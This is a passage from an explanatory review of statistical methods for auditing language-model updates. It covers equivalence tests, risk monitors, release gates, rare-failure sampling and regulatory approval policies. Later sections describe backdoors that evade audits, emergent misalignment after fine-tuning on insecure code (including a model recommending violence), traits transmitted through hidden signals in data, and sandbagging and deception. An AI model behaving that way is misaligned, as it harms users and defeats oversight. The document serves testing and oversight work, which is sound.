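The verdict applies only to the toxic rate. The rate can stay the same even if an update replaces mild insults with threats of violence. The score also doesn't record which prompts lead to toxic replies. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

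A tester can recover some of this information without comparing whole replies, for example by sorting toxicity scores into five severity bands or by testing several properties separately. To show that all the properties are within their tolerances, the tester can run each equivalence test at the usual 5% level. If any property has shifted too far, a false pass requires that property's test to pass wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time.

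But the chance of passing a harmless update falls. If each of five tests has 80% power and their results are independent, all five pass about 33% of the time. For all five to pass 80% of the time, each test needs about 96% power. If each of the five properties has shifted as much as update A's toxic rate, the tester would need about 28,000 replies from each model instead of 15,500, and would have to score every reply on all five properties.

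## Should the tolerance limit the size of a shift or the harm it does?

Suppose another update, C, cuts the toxic rate in the running example from 2.0% to 0.5%. Its distance from the baseline is 0.015, so a test with a tolerance of 0.005 should raise an alarm, just as it would if the rate had risen to 3.5%. Richter and colleagues' test flagged a better translation model for the same reason. A tester who only wants to detect deterioration can instead score each reply with a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for worse replies, and test whether the average loss has risen by more than ε. Statisticians call the average loss the risk. For yes/no toxicity scores, the loss is the score itself and the risk is the toxic rate.

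Ignoring improvements also reduces the data needed. Without the gambler who bets on a fall in Chugg and colleagues' test, the other gambler has to multiply their wealth by 20 instead of 40, which takes about a fifth fewer prompts.

### Testing whether the risk has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed such a test for a model that stays the same while its inputs change. A diagnostic model sees different patients during the flu season, for example, but may be as accurate as before, and retraining it would then waste money. Their hypotheses are

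H₀: R_new ≤ R_old + ε against H₁: R_new > R_old + ε

where R_old is the model's risk on the original data and R_new its risk on the new data.

The tester doesn't know either risk, so the test uses an upper bound U on the old risk and a lower bound L on the new one. The tester calculates U from a fixed sample of labelled examples, for which they know the right answers. L comes from a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every observation. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the tester can check the results as often as they like. The tester can use the betting method again to construct L. For each possible risk m, a gambler bets that the true risk is higher than m, and L is the lowest m that the gambler has not yet won enough to reject.

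The tester raises an alarm when L > U + ε. If the new risk is within the tolerance, this can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Giving each bound an error probability of 2.5% therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used an image classifier that gives a set of possible labels for each picture, which they had tuned so that the set would omit the correct label at most 10% of the time. They calculated U from 1,000 clean pictures, set ε to 0.05, and then added artificial fog at three strengths. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, only moving the digits sideways consistently did enough harm, although it looks like the mildest corruption to a person. Measuring the loss can therefore reveal harm that people would not expect from the size of the visible change.

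One of the alarm rule's two weaknesses is that uncertainty about the old risk doesn't shrink as new data arrive. If 20 of 1,000 baseline replies are toxic, a 97.5% upper bound on the toxic rate is about 3.1%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, L has to exceed 3.6% to trigger an alarm. An update with a toxic rate of 3.0% would probably never trigger one, however many of its replies the tester collected.

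The other weakness appears when the inputs keep drifting. There is then no single new risk, so the test uses the average risk over all the new data so far, and a long good period can hide a recent deterioration. Suppose a monitor has seen 1,000 replies with a toxic rate of 2.0% when update B raises the rate to 4.0%. The average passes 2.5% only after about 330 more replies, and the monitor needs further replies to confirm the increase with confidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every observation. But false alarms then become inevitable in the long run, and the guarantee is only that the first comes after at least 1/α observations on average. A monitor that should raise no more than one false alarm in 10,000 replies would need an α of 0.0001. A tester who knows the date of an update can avoid this by starting one new test on that date.

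### Fixed inputs and a changed model

The same hypotheses work for a model update if R_old is the baseline model's risk and R_new is the updated model's risk on the same prompts. The proof requires only independent observations and a loss with known upper and lower limits, so it holds whether the data or the model has changed.

Keeping the prompts fixed also allows a better test. If the baseline model is still available, the tester can send each prompt to both models and bet on the difference between their losses, with the betting score

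S = 1 + λ(b′ − b − ε)

where b and b′ are the losses of the baseline and updated models and λ is the stake. This is the repaired betting score with the trained network replaced by a fixed loss. It needs no separate bound on the old risk, so the permanent allowance for a small baseline sample disappears. With the best stake, it detects update B after about 1,510 prompts, as before, and it raises an alarm for update C with a probability of at most 5%, however many prompts the tester uses.

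If the tester uses live requests instead of a fixed prompt set, a rise in risk may come from a change in what users ask rather than from the update. Sending the same live requests to both the old and the updated model separates the two causes.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used fixed questions to test whether cheaper ways of running a language model lower its accuracy. They count only the questions on which exactly one of the two versions is right. If accuracy has not changed, each such flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so an excess of newly wrong answers is evidence of deterioration. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, a method from 1947. The table shows three of their results for Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks:

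| Change | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same setup run again) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The two forms of quantization changed almost the same number of scores, but only one made the model worse. Judging from the figures, that one produced about 1,240 newly wrong answers and 1,040 newly right ones. A 5% limit on the share of scores that change, which Kübler and colleagues take from earlier work, would have rejected both forms.

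Their test looks only for a loss of accuracy and has no tolerance, so with enough questions it will flag any loss, however small. They point out that a slightly less accurate model can still be worth using if it is much cheaper. The 90% confidence interval for the 0.79-point loss is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so a company could accept the change if its tolerance were two points but would need more data if it were one.

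### Testing with few labels or none

All of these tests require the tester to know how bad each reply is. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but judging medical advice may take a doctor. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of these judgements or do without them.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input alone. These predictions were poor, so the researchers counted how many exceeded a threshold instead of averaging them. Such predictions can often identify which inputs are likely to cause large errors even when they get the size of the errors wrong. The limit on false alarms assumes that false warnings, where the predicted error is high but the true error is low, are no more common in the new data than in the original data, which nobody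 can check without labels.

In 7,273 simulated shifts on four datasets, the counting method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. These results are not fully comparable, because the researchers counted a shift as harmful for each method if that method would have raised an alarm given the true labels. By that standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the counting method and 1,218 for the averaging method. In a test on US census data from different states and years, the researchers used the same definition of harm for both methods. The counting method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with 2% false alarms, and the averaging method detected 1%.

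This method can't detect a harmful update on a fixed prompt set, because the second model uses only the input and so makes the same predictions whichever version answers. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the changed model's own uncertainty instead. They studied image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled pictures, and compared the average risk of all the adjusted versions so far with the original model's risk plus ε. The tester recalibrates the uncertainty threshold for each new version, using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. Their method also needs a somewhat weaker assumption, because it allows false warnings to become more common as long as the increase doesn't exceed the share of errors that the warnings miss.

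In one of the experiments, an excessive learning rate made a classifier put every picture in the same class. With a tolerance of 0.2, the monitor raised an alarm soon after. But when only the last layer adapted, the classifier's uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones well enough, and the alarm failed even under severe shifts. An update that makes a language model confidently wrong could make the method fail in the same way.

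A small number of true labels removes the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose an automatic judge finds 3.0% of a large set of replies toxic. On a separate sample that people have also rated, the judge finds 2.8% toxic and the people 2.0%. The judge is 0.8 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 2.2%. The corrected estimate is right on average even with a bad judge, but it is less precise.

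Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled questions at each step and a permitted false alarm rate of 25%. From step 200 they added questions that the model couldn't answer, and its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas using the labelled questions alone. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and a rule that adjusts how much weight its labels get. The earlier alarms are useful, but the improvement is modest given that the method used sixteen times as many questions.

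The same correction could help when a classifier overstates the change from a model update, as it did for the Korean answers in Nikkumbh and colleagues' study. People would have to rate a random sample of answers from both the old and new models, because a change of style can alter the classifier's bias.

### Release gates for model updates

Software developers use regression tests to check that a new version still does what the old one did. A release gate runs these tests automatically and blocks any version that fails. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes such a gate for companies that build on somebody else's language model. The company writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by type of risk, and sets a separate limit for each group. In the paper's example, at least 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the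 right format, and no code may violate the security rules. Zhou recommends a similar fixed set of tests to catch weaker refusals or new errors while ignoring harmless differences in wording.

The argument for separate limits is that an overall score can hide a loss in one area. Chishti and colleagues offer only weak evidence for this. They ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models and found that database and authentication code stayed stable, while structured output often changed. For example, one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python. But they report no overall score that could have hidden these failures, and they describe their thresholds as "intuitive". Even a limit of zero violations can let some through in practice, because if 100 independent tests find no violation, the true rate could still be about 3%.

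Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, give a clearer example. Their tool makes small changes to a text for which the correct effect on the answer is known. An extra space should leave the answer unchanged, and adding "not" should often reverse it. The tool compares how often two versions of a text classifier behave correctly, using only the texts that both versions originally classified correctly. After one retraining, accuracy on a test of logical inference rose from 46% to 73%, so the update would have passed an accuracy test, but the share of answers unchanged by an extra space fell from 69% to 45%.

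Over three successive updates, *Alteron* flagged 16 of 81 comparisons, and 11 of the 16 would have blocked a release. Most came from distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and only one came from quantization. The tool flags a comparison when the pass rate falls by more than a configurable threshold. The paper doesn't give the threshold used, so we can't tell from the 16 flags how serious the typical regression was.

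The tool also compares the measured fall with the threshold directly, without allowing for chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated what happens with such a rule. They gave a model 32 separate categories, or slices, with 512 examples each, and made it slightly worse than the tolerance allowed in one of them:

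| The gate releases the update if | Harmful update released |
|---|---|
| every measured fall is within the tolerance | 41% |
| no fall is significantly beyond the tolerance | 99.7% |
| every fall is significantly within the tolerance | 2.6% |

The last rule is a one-sided equivalence test, usually called a non-inferiority test. The simulated loss was hard to detect because it was only a tenth larger than the tolerance, but the middle rule can also miss a large loss. Zhang, Wu and Qian calculate that if the true fall is four times the tolerance of 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, the middle rule still releases the update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. However, in their experiments with real data, the non-inferiority test kept the old model every time because there were too few examples to prove that the new one was good enough.

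A gate also needs a fixed point of comparison. *Alteron* compares each version with the last accepted one, so small losses can add up. Four successive updates that each raise the toxic rate by half a percentage point would all be within a tolerance of 0.005, but together they would take the rate from 2.0% to 4.0%, as update B does. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that comparing every version with the original limits the total loss in each category to the tolerance plus a margin for measurement error, however many updates there are. Comparing each version with the best level reached so far also protects later improvements.

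Hamm and Zhang also provide the best evidence that averages hide losses in individual categories. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite its own prompt. When the gate checked only the average score, performance in at least one category fell too far at some point in 13 of 30 runs, while the average rose. None of these losses was visible in the final version, so a test at the end would have missed them. When the gate set a limit for each category, measured from the original or the best level, no such loss occurred in 30 runs. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate that combines several of these ideas. The gate requires a statistically significant improvement, allows accuracy to fall by no more than five points on any earlier release's test set, and counts a check that nobody ran as failed.

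### What each kind of tolerance can miss

A limit on harm works well when people agree on what is worse. Nobody wants more wrong answers to arithmetic problems, so an alarm for improved accuracy would waste time. People disagree about other behaviours. If a model starts refusing more questions about medicines, one customer may consider it safer and another may consider it useless. A limit on how far the refusal rate can move in either direction lets the tester detect the change without first settling that dispute.

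A loss covers only the harms someone thought of, which is its main weakness. Update C cut the toxic rate to 0.5%, but suppose it did so by refusing any request that mentions religion or politics. It would pass a test for a rise in toxicity. A distance test on the same scores would flag the change, and whoever investigated would probably find the refusals. An unexpected improvement can mean that something else has gone wrong. The distance test helps here only because the toxic rate changed. If the new refusals had replaced only harmless replies, neither test would have detected them.

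An average loss can also stay the same when the scores themselves change. Suppose the toxicity score of 10% of replies rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while that of another 40% falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The average is unchanged, although one reply in ten has become much more offensive. Richter and colleagues' network could learn to detect this difference, whereas a tester using a loss would have to think of counting replies that score above, say, 0.8. If the network raised an alarm, somebody would still have to read the replies and judge what had changed.

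One audit can therefore use both kinds of tolerance. There is good reason to block an update if an agreed loss is proven to have risen, and to examine it if the model's behaviour has shifted a large distance in any direction. Both tests can use the same replies, and splitting a 5% false alarm rate equally between them takes about 23% more prompts than running one test at the full 5%.

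## Which harmful changes can stay within a tolerance?

An audit that limits both the distance and the average loss can still pass a harmful update. It calculates both over the whole prompt set, so a change that ruins the replies to a few prompts barely affects either.

### Changes on very few prompts

Suppose an update changes a model's behaviour on only a fraction r of the prompts. The behaviour distributions before and after the update then have 1 − r of their probability in common, so no event's probability can change by more than r. The total variation distance is therefore at most r, however bad the new replies are. The neural net distance is at most 2qr, because a network's outputs for two scores can't differ by more than 2q. The average loss can't rise by more than r, because the loss for a single reply is at most 1.

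With a tolerance of 0.005, an update could give the worst possible reply to one prompt in 200 and still pass.

Setting the tolerance to zero seldom helps detect a change that affects few enough prompts. Suppose an update affects one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 4,000 prompts, the most that Richter and colleagues used in a toxicity test, misses every affected prompt with probability (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. Even if the sample contains one or two of them, an exact test of behaviour scores will usually miss the change. In the betting test, the gambler's wealth has to grow twentyfold before the test reports a change, and two affected prompts can't quadruple it. If every affected prompt now gets a toxic reply, the toxic rate in the running example rises from 2.00% to 2.01%. An exact comparison of the two rates would need about 31 million replies from each model to have an 80% chance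 of detecting this increase.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which they attribute to treating the audit as a hypothesis test. A test sensitive to small changes in the weights may still raise an alarm, but it won't show which prompts are affected.

A tester is more likely to find rare failures by sampling more often where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10 million randomly chosen inputs. They then tested three models on school maths problems generated from templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that the failures were concentrated on a few values. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which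 the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Their method starts with random problems, then repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the values that produced failures. To avoid exaggerating the failure rate, it divides the weight of each failure by how many times more often it draws that problem than random sampling would. A failure on a problem drawn 50 times as often therefore counts as one fiftieth. Statisticians call this importance sampling. For the same precision, the method needed 156 times fewer replies than random sampling in the best case, but only 3.7 times fewer in another. It could also distinguish models that both scored above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

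To test an update this way, the tester would need to search for failures in each version separately, because the two versions may fail on different prompts. The search also has no failures to guide it until it finds the first one. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures, and their templates had only about 100,000 variants each, far fewer than the prompts a user could write. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. If the updated model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one unusual phrase, the tester could get an estimate of zero for both versions.

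Another approach is to send each prompt many times. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts will almost always look safe if the tester sends it only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability, p, that a prompt produces a harmful reply, for a few hundred or thousand prompts. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

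Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes tested, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. A tester could compare forecasts for the baseline and updated models, but tenfold errors would hide many changes. The method also assumes that the larger set comes from the same source as the sample, and the sample may be too small to show how the most extreme prompts behave.

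Testing a prompt can require thousands of replies, but two newer methods reduce the number. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 replies to a prompt usually gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate on unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure, which they identify from the model's internal representations. A regulator with only API access can't see those representations. Both methods make it easier to measure rare replies to a known prompt, but the tester still has to find the prompt.

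### Behaviours that nobody scores

A tester can also miss a harmful change that affects most prompts because the test measures something else. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even training on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious training does. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming; for example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

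Most studies of the effect report a single rate, the share of answers to a small set of open questions that an AI judge considers misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared this rate with separate measurements of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

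Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.2.

The single rate was a good guide to the average size of the change but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same single rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. After training on insecure code, the single rate averaged 0.00 across the eight models although discrimination had risen by 0.18, so a developer who relied on the single rate would have had no reason to investigate.

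Richter and colleagues suggest that a score only loosely related to the behaviour of interest can still help detect a change. Domingues and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the behaviour, as the single rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility towards humans but only 28% of the variation in deception.

Not every narrow fine-tuning has such wide effects. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers also barely changed, although Nikkumbh and colleagues found more unsafe Korean answers after training on harmless instructions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations. These results make the effect hard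 to predict, so they don't give a tester a good reason to leave behaviours out of the test.

Reading the training data is also an unreliable way to decide what to score. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though a reviewer would have seen only lists of ordinary numbers.

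The obvious remedy is to score more behaviours, with either one tolerance for all of them or one for each. With a single ε, the betting network of Richter and colleagues receives all the scores for a reply at once. The network can ignore every score but one, so the overall distance is at least as large as the distance for any single behaviour, and the same ε limits the shift in every behaviour. Suppose a shift of half a percentage point matters for toxicity, but only a shift of five points matters for refusals. With an ε equivalent to half a point, the test would flag a harmless one-point rise in refusals, while an ε equivalent to five points would be much too loose for toxicity.

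Running a separate test for each behaviour solves this problem but can miss changes in how behaviours combine. Suppose 10% of a model's replies give medical advice and a different 10% contain a factual error. After an update, both rates are still 10%, but every reply that gives medical advice now contains an error. Separate tests would miss this change. A test of both scores together could detect it, because the total variation distance between the distributions of score pairs before and after the update is 0.2.

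The tester also has to divide the false alarm rate among the separate tests (the Bonferroni correction). With eight behaviours and an overall rate of 5%, the repaired betting test would need about 2,560 prompts to detect update B, compared with 1,510 for toxicity alone. The increase is modest because wealth grows exponentially with the number of prompts. Even with 50 behaviours, the test would need only about 2.3 times as many prompts as with one.

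Finding a good scoring function for each behaviour is harder. Richter and colleagues mention that deception, hallucination and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) may be difficult to judge from a prompt and reply alone. The choice of questions also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after narrow training is broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activations on a question before the training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, a developer could use the activations to choose test questions. But no list of behaviours is complete, so a tester who scores 50 of them may still miss a change in another.

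### Small changes that add up

Small changes can also add up over a series of updates when each version is compared with the last accepted one, as in *Alteron*. The total variation and neural net distances both obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version to the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. If each of k updates moves the behaviour by at most ε, the last version can be up to kε from the original.

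Suppose each update raises the toxic rate by 0.4 percentage points, with a tolerance of 0.5:

| Version | Toxic rate | Rise from previous version | Rise from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Update 2 | 2.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Update 3 | 3.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Update 4 | 3.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Update 5 | 4.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

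Every update passes when compared with the previous version, although the fifth is as toxic as update B. Comparing each update with the original version should flag the second update. To show with 80% power that the second update's rise in toxicity exceeds the tolerance, the tester needs about 32,000 replies from each model. A tester who can't collect that many can show the same for the third update with only about 6,400 replies from each model.

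The total is smaller if some updates raise the rate and others lower it, but a model can keep getting worse for ordinary reasons. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) mentions manufacturers who simplify a model to save money or repeatedly fit it too closely to the training data. The paper studies how a regulator could approve such updates automatically. Feng, Emerson and Simon were concerned about "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, successive drugs can gradually become less effective.

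They simulated a medical test judged by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. They compared six approval policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the first version forever.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** tests each update against the last approved version, at the 5% level.
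- **Baseline** tests each update against the first version, at the 5% level.
- **aACP-BAC** tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the number of bad approvals.
- **aACP-BABR** does the same, but allows more errors when the software has clearly improved.

The aACP-BAC policy (automatic algorithmic change protocol, bad approval count) compares an update with the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops as soon as the update fails a comparison. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. A bad update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so making many comparisons does not increase the probability of this error.

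The policy also has an error budget, which was 0.2 in the simulations. Testing an update at the 1% level, for example, uses 0.01 of the budget. The policy gets this amount back after a fixed number of rounds, here 15. The expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds is therefore at most 0.2. If the policy divided its budget evenly, with one update per round, it would test each update at a level of about 1.3%, which is stricter than the 5% level used by Reset and Baseline.

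The BABR in the other policy's name stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A benchmark is an approved version shown to be better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, so each new benchmark adds to the error budget. It applies a similar limit to versions wrongly declared benchmarks. Ordinary approvals don't add to the budget, because a company could then inflate it by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

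The table shows sensitivity under each policy, averaged over 50 runs. The first two columns of figures give sensitivity at the end of the simulation, and the last two give the average over all rounds. The results for specificity are similar.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | More training data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
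| Blind | not shown | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the gradual decline, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Reset approved about nine updates in 200 rounds, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points, although the tolerance was five. At its worst, Reset averaged 1.18 bad approvals in a 15-round period. Baseline averaged 0.06, and the two policies with error budgets made none.

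Baseline, which compared updates with the original version, did much worse when the software first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. It approved about 42 updates and averaged up to 6.3 bad approvals in a 15-round period, because the original was so weak that later versions could lose most of their gains and still beat it. Reset did well in this simulation because it compared each update with the improved version. The two policies with error budgets did well in both simulations because they compared updates with all the approved versions.

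The error budgets also delayed good updates. When the manufacturer retrained the model on a growing dataset, average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower than with Reset and almost ten points lower than with Blind. When updates brought large improvements, it was between 1.4 and 1.8 points lower than with Reset. By the end of both simulations, the policies that allowed updates had reached nearly the same sensitivity, so the cost was mostly a delay. (The paper's text puts the final gap between aACP-BABR and Reset at 4% in the last simulation, but the results table gives 80.2% for both.)

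Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors forever without holding back many good updates. If a policy never recovered the error budget it had used, it would eventually have too little left to approve anything. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the approvals in between to an automatic policy.

Which version of a language model to compare updates with depends on what the tolerance limits. If it limits the distance from the behaviour that evaluators examined, comparing each update with the original is enough, because the total shift then can't exceed ε. If it limits harm, a model can improve and then lose those improvements without failing this comparison. The tester then also needs to compare each update with the best version so far, as in the gate that Hamm and Zhang tested.

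### When the original becomes outdated

The earlier simulations assume that patients stay the same. In another simulation, conditions changed so that an update could look better than the current version for a while, although it was worse on average. The aACP-BAC policy approved some of these updates and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version. Averaged over all rounds, the gap was about 2.5 percentage points.

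Keeping the first version is not always safe either. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Its average loss, where lower is better, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years of records. The true increase may have been larger, because the hospital had shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy. In a second experiment, a model predicted Yelp star ratings from the text of reviews, and its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Neither model had changed, so a test comparing each with its original version would have found a distance of zero.

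Feng proposes a method that runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those whose approved models have recently had smaller losses. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for example by referring the patient to a doctor, but this adds a fixed penalty to the loss. As long as conditions don't change too quickly, the tester can choose settings that keep the expected average loss, including any penalties, below the penalty for declining plus a chosen margin. No fixed policy was best in all four of Feng's simulations. Feng's method, given 12 policies, did about as well as the best fixed policy in each simulation, or better.

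On the hospital data, the method's average loss was about 0.08, compared with 0.075 for approving every update blindly, which happened to work well there. The method needs correct answers for a sample of new cases in every round. A hospital eventually learns which patients died, but a company running a chatbot seldom learns which of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The method also limits only the average loss, so it does not protect against rare failures.

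A language model's original version can become outdated in the same way. If doctors learn that a common drug is dangerous, a model evaluated before the discovery will keep recommending it, and a strict tolerance on distance from the original may block the correction. A tester can check for this by occasionally running the original on recent prompts with known answers. If its loss has risen by more than the tolerance, staying close to it no longer protects users. The original is also the wrong reference after a deliberate change that evaluators have examined and approved, such as a new policy on medical questions.

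The new baseline should be a version that has passed a full evaluation. If passing the tolerance test were enough, every approved update would become the next baseline, and the tester would again be comparing each version only with the previous one. Full evaluations can also allow gradual decline if the evaluators judge each version only by how much it has changed from the last baseline. Suppose they accept a toxic rate of 2.4% as the new baseline. The tolerance then allows up to 2.9%, and if they later accept 2.8% as the baseline, it allows up to 3.3%. A fixed ceiling, such as a toxic rate of 3% on an unchanged prompt set, limits the total decline however often the baseline changes.
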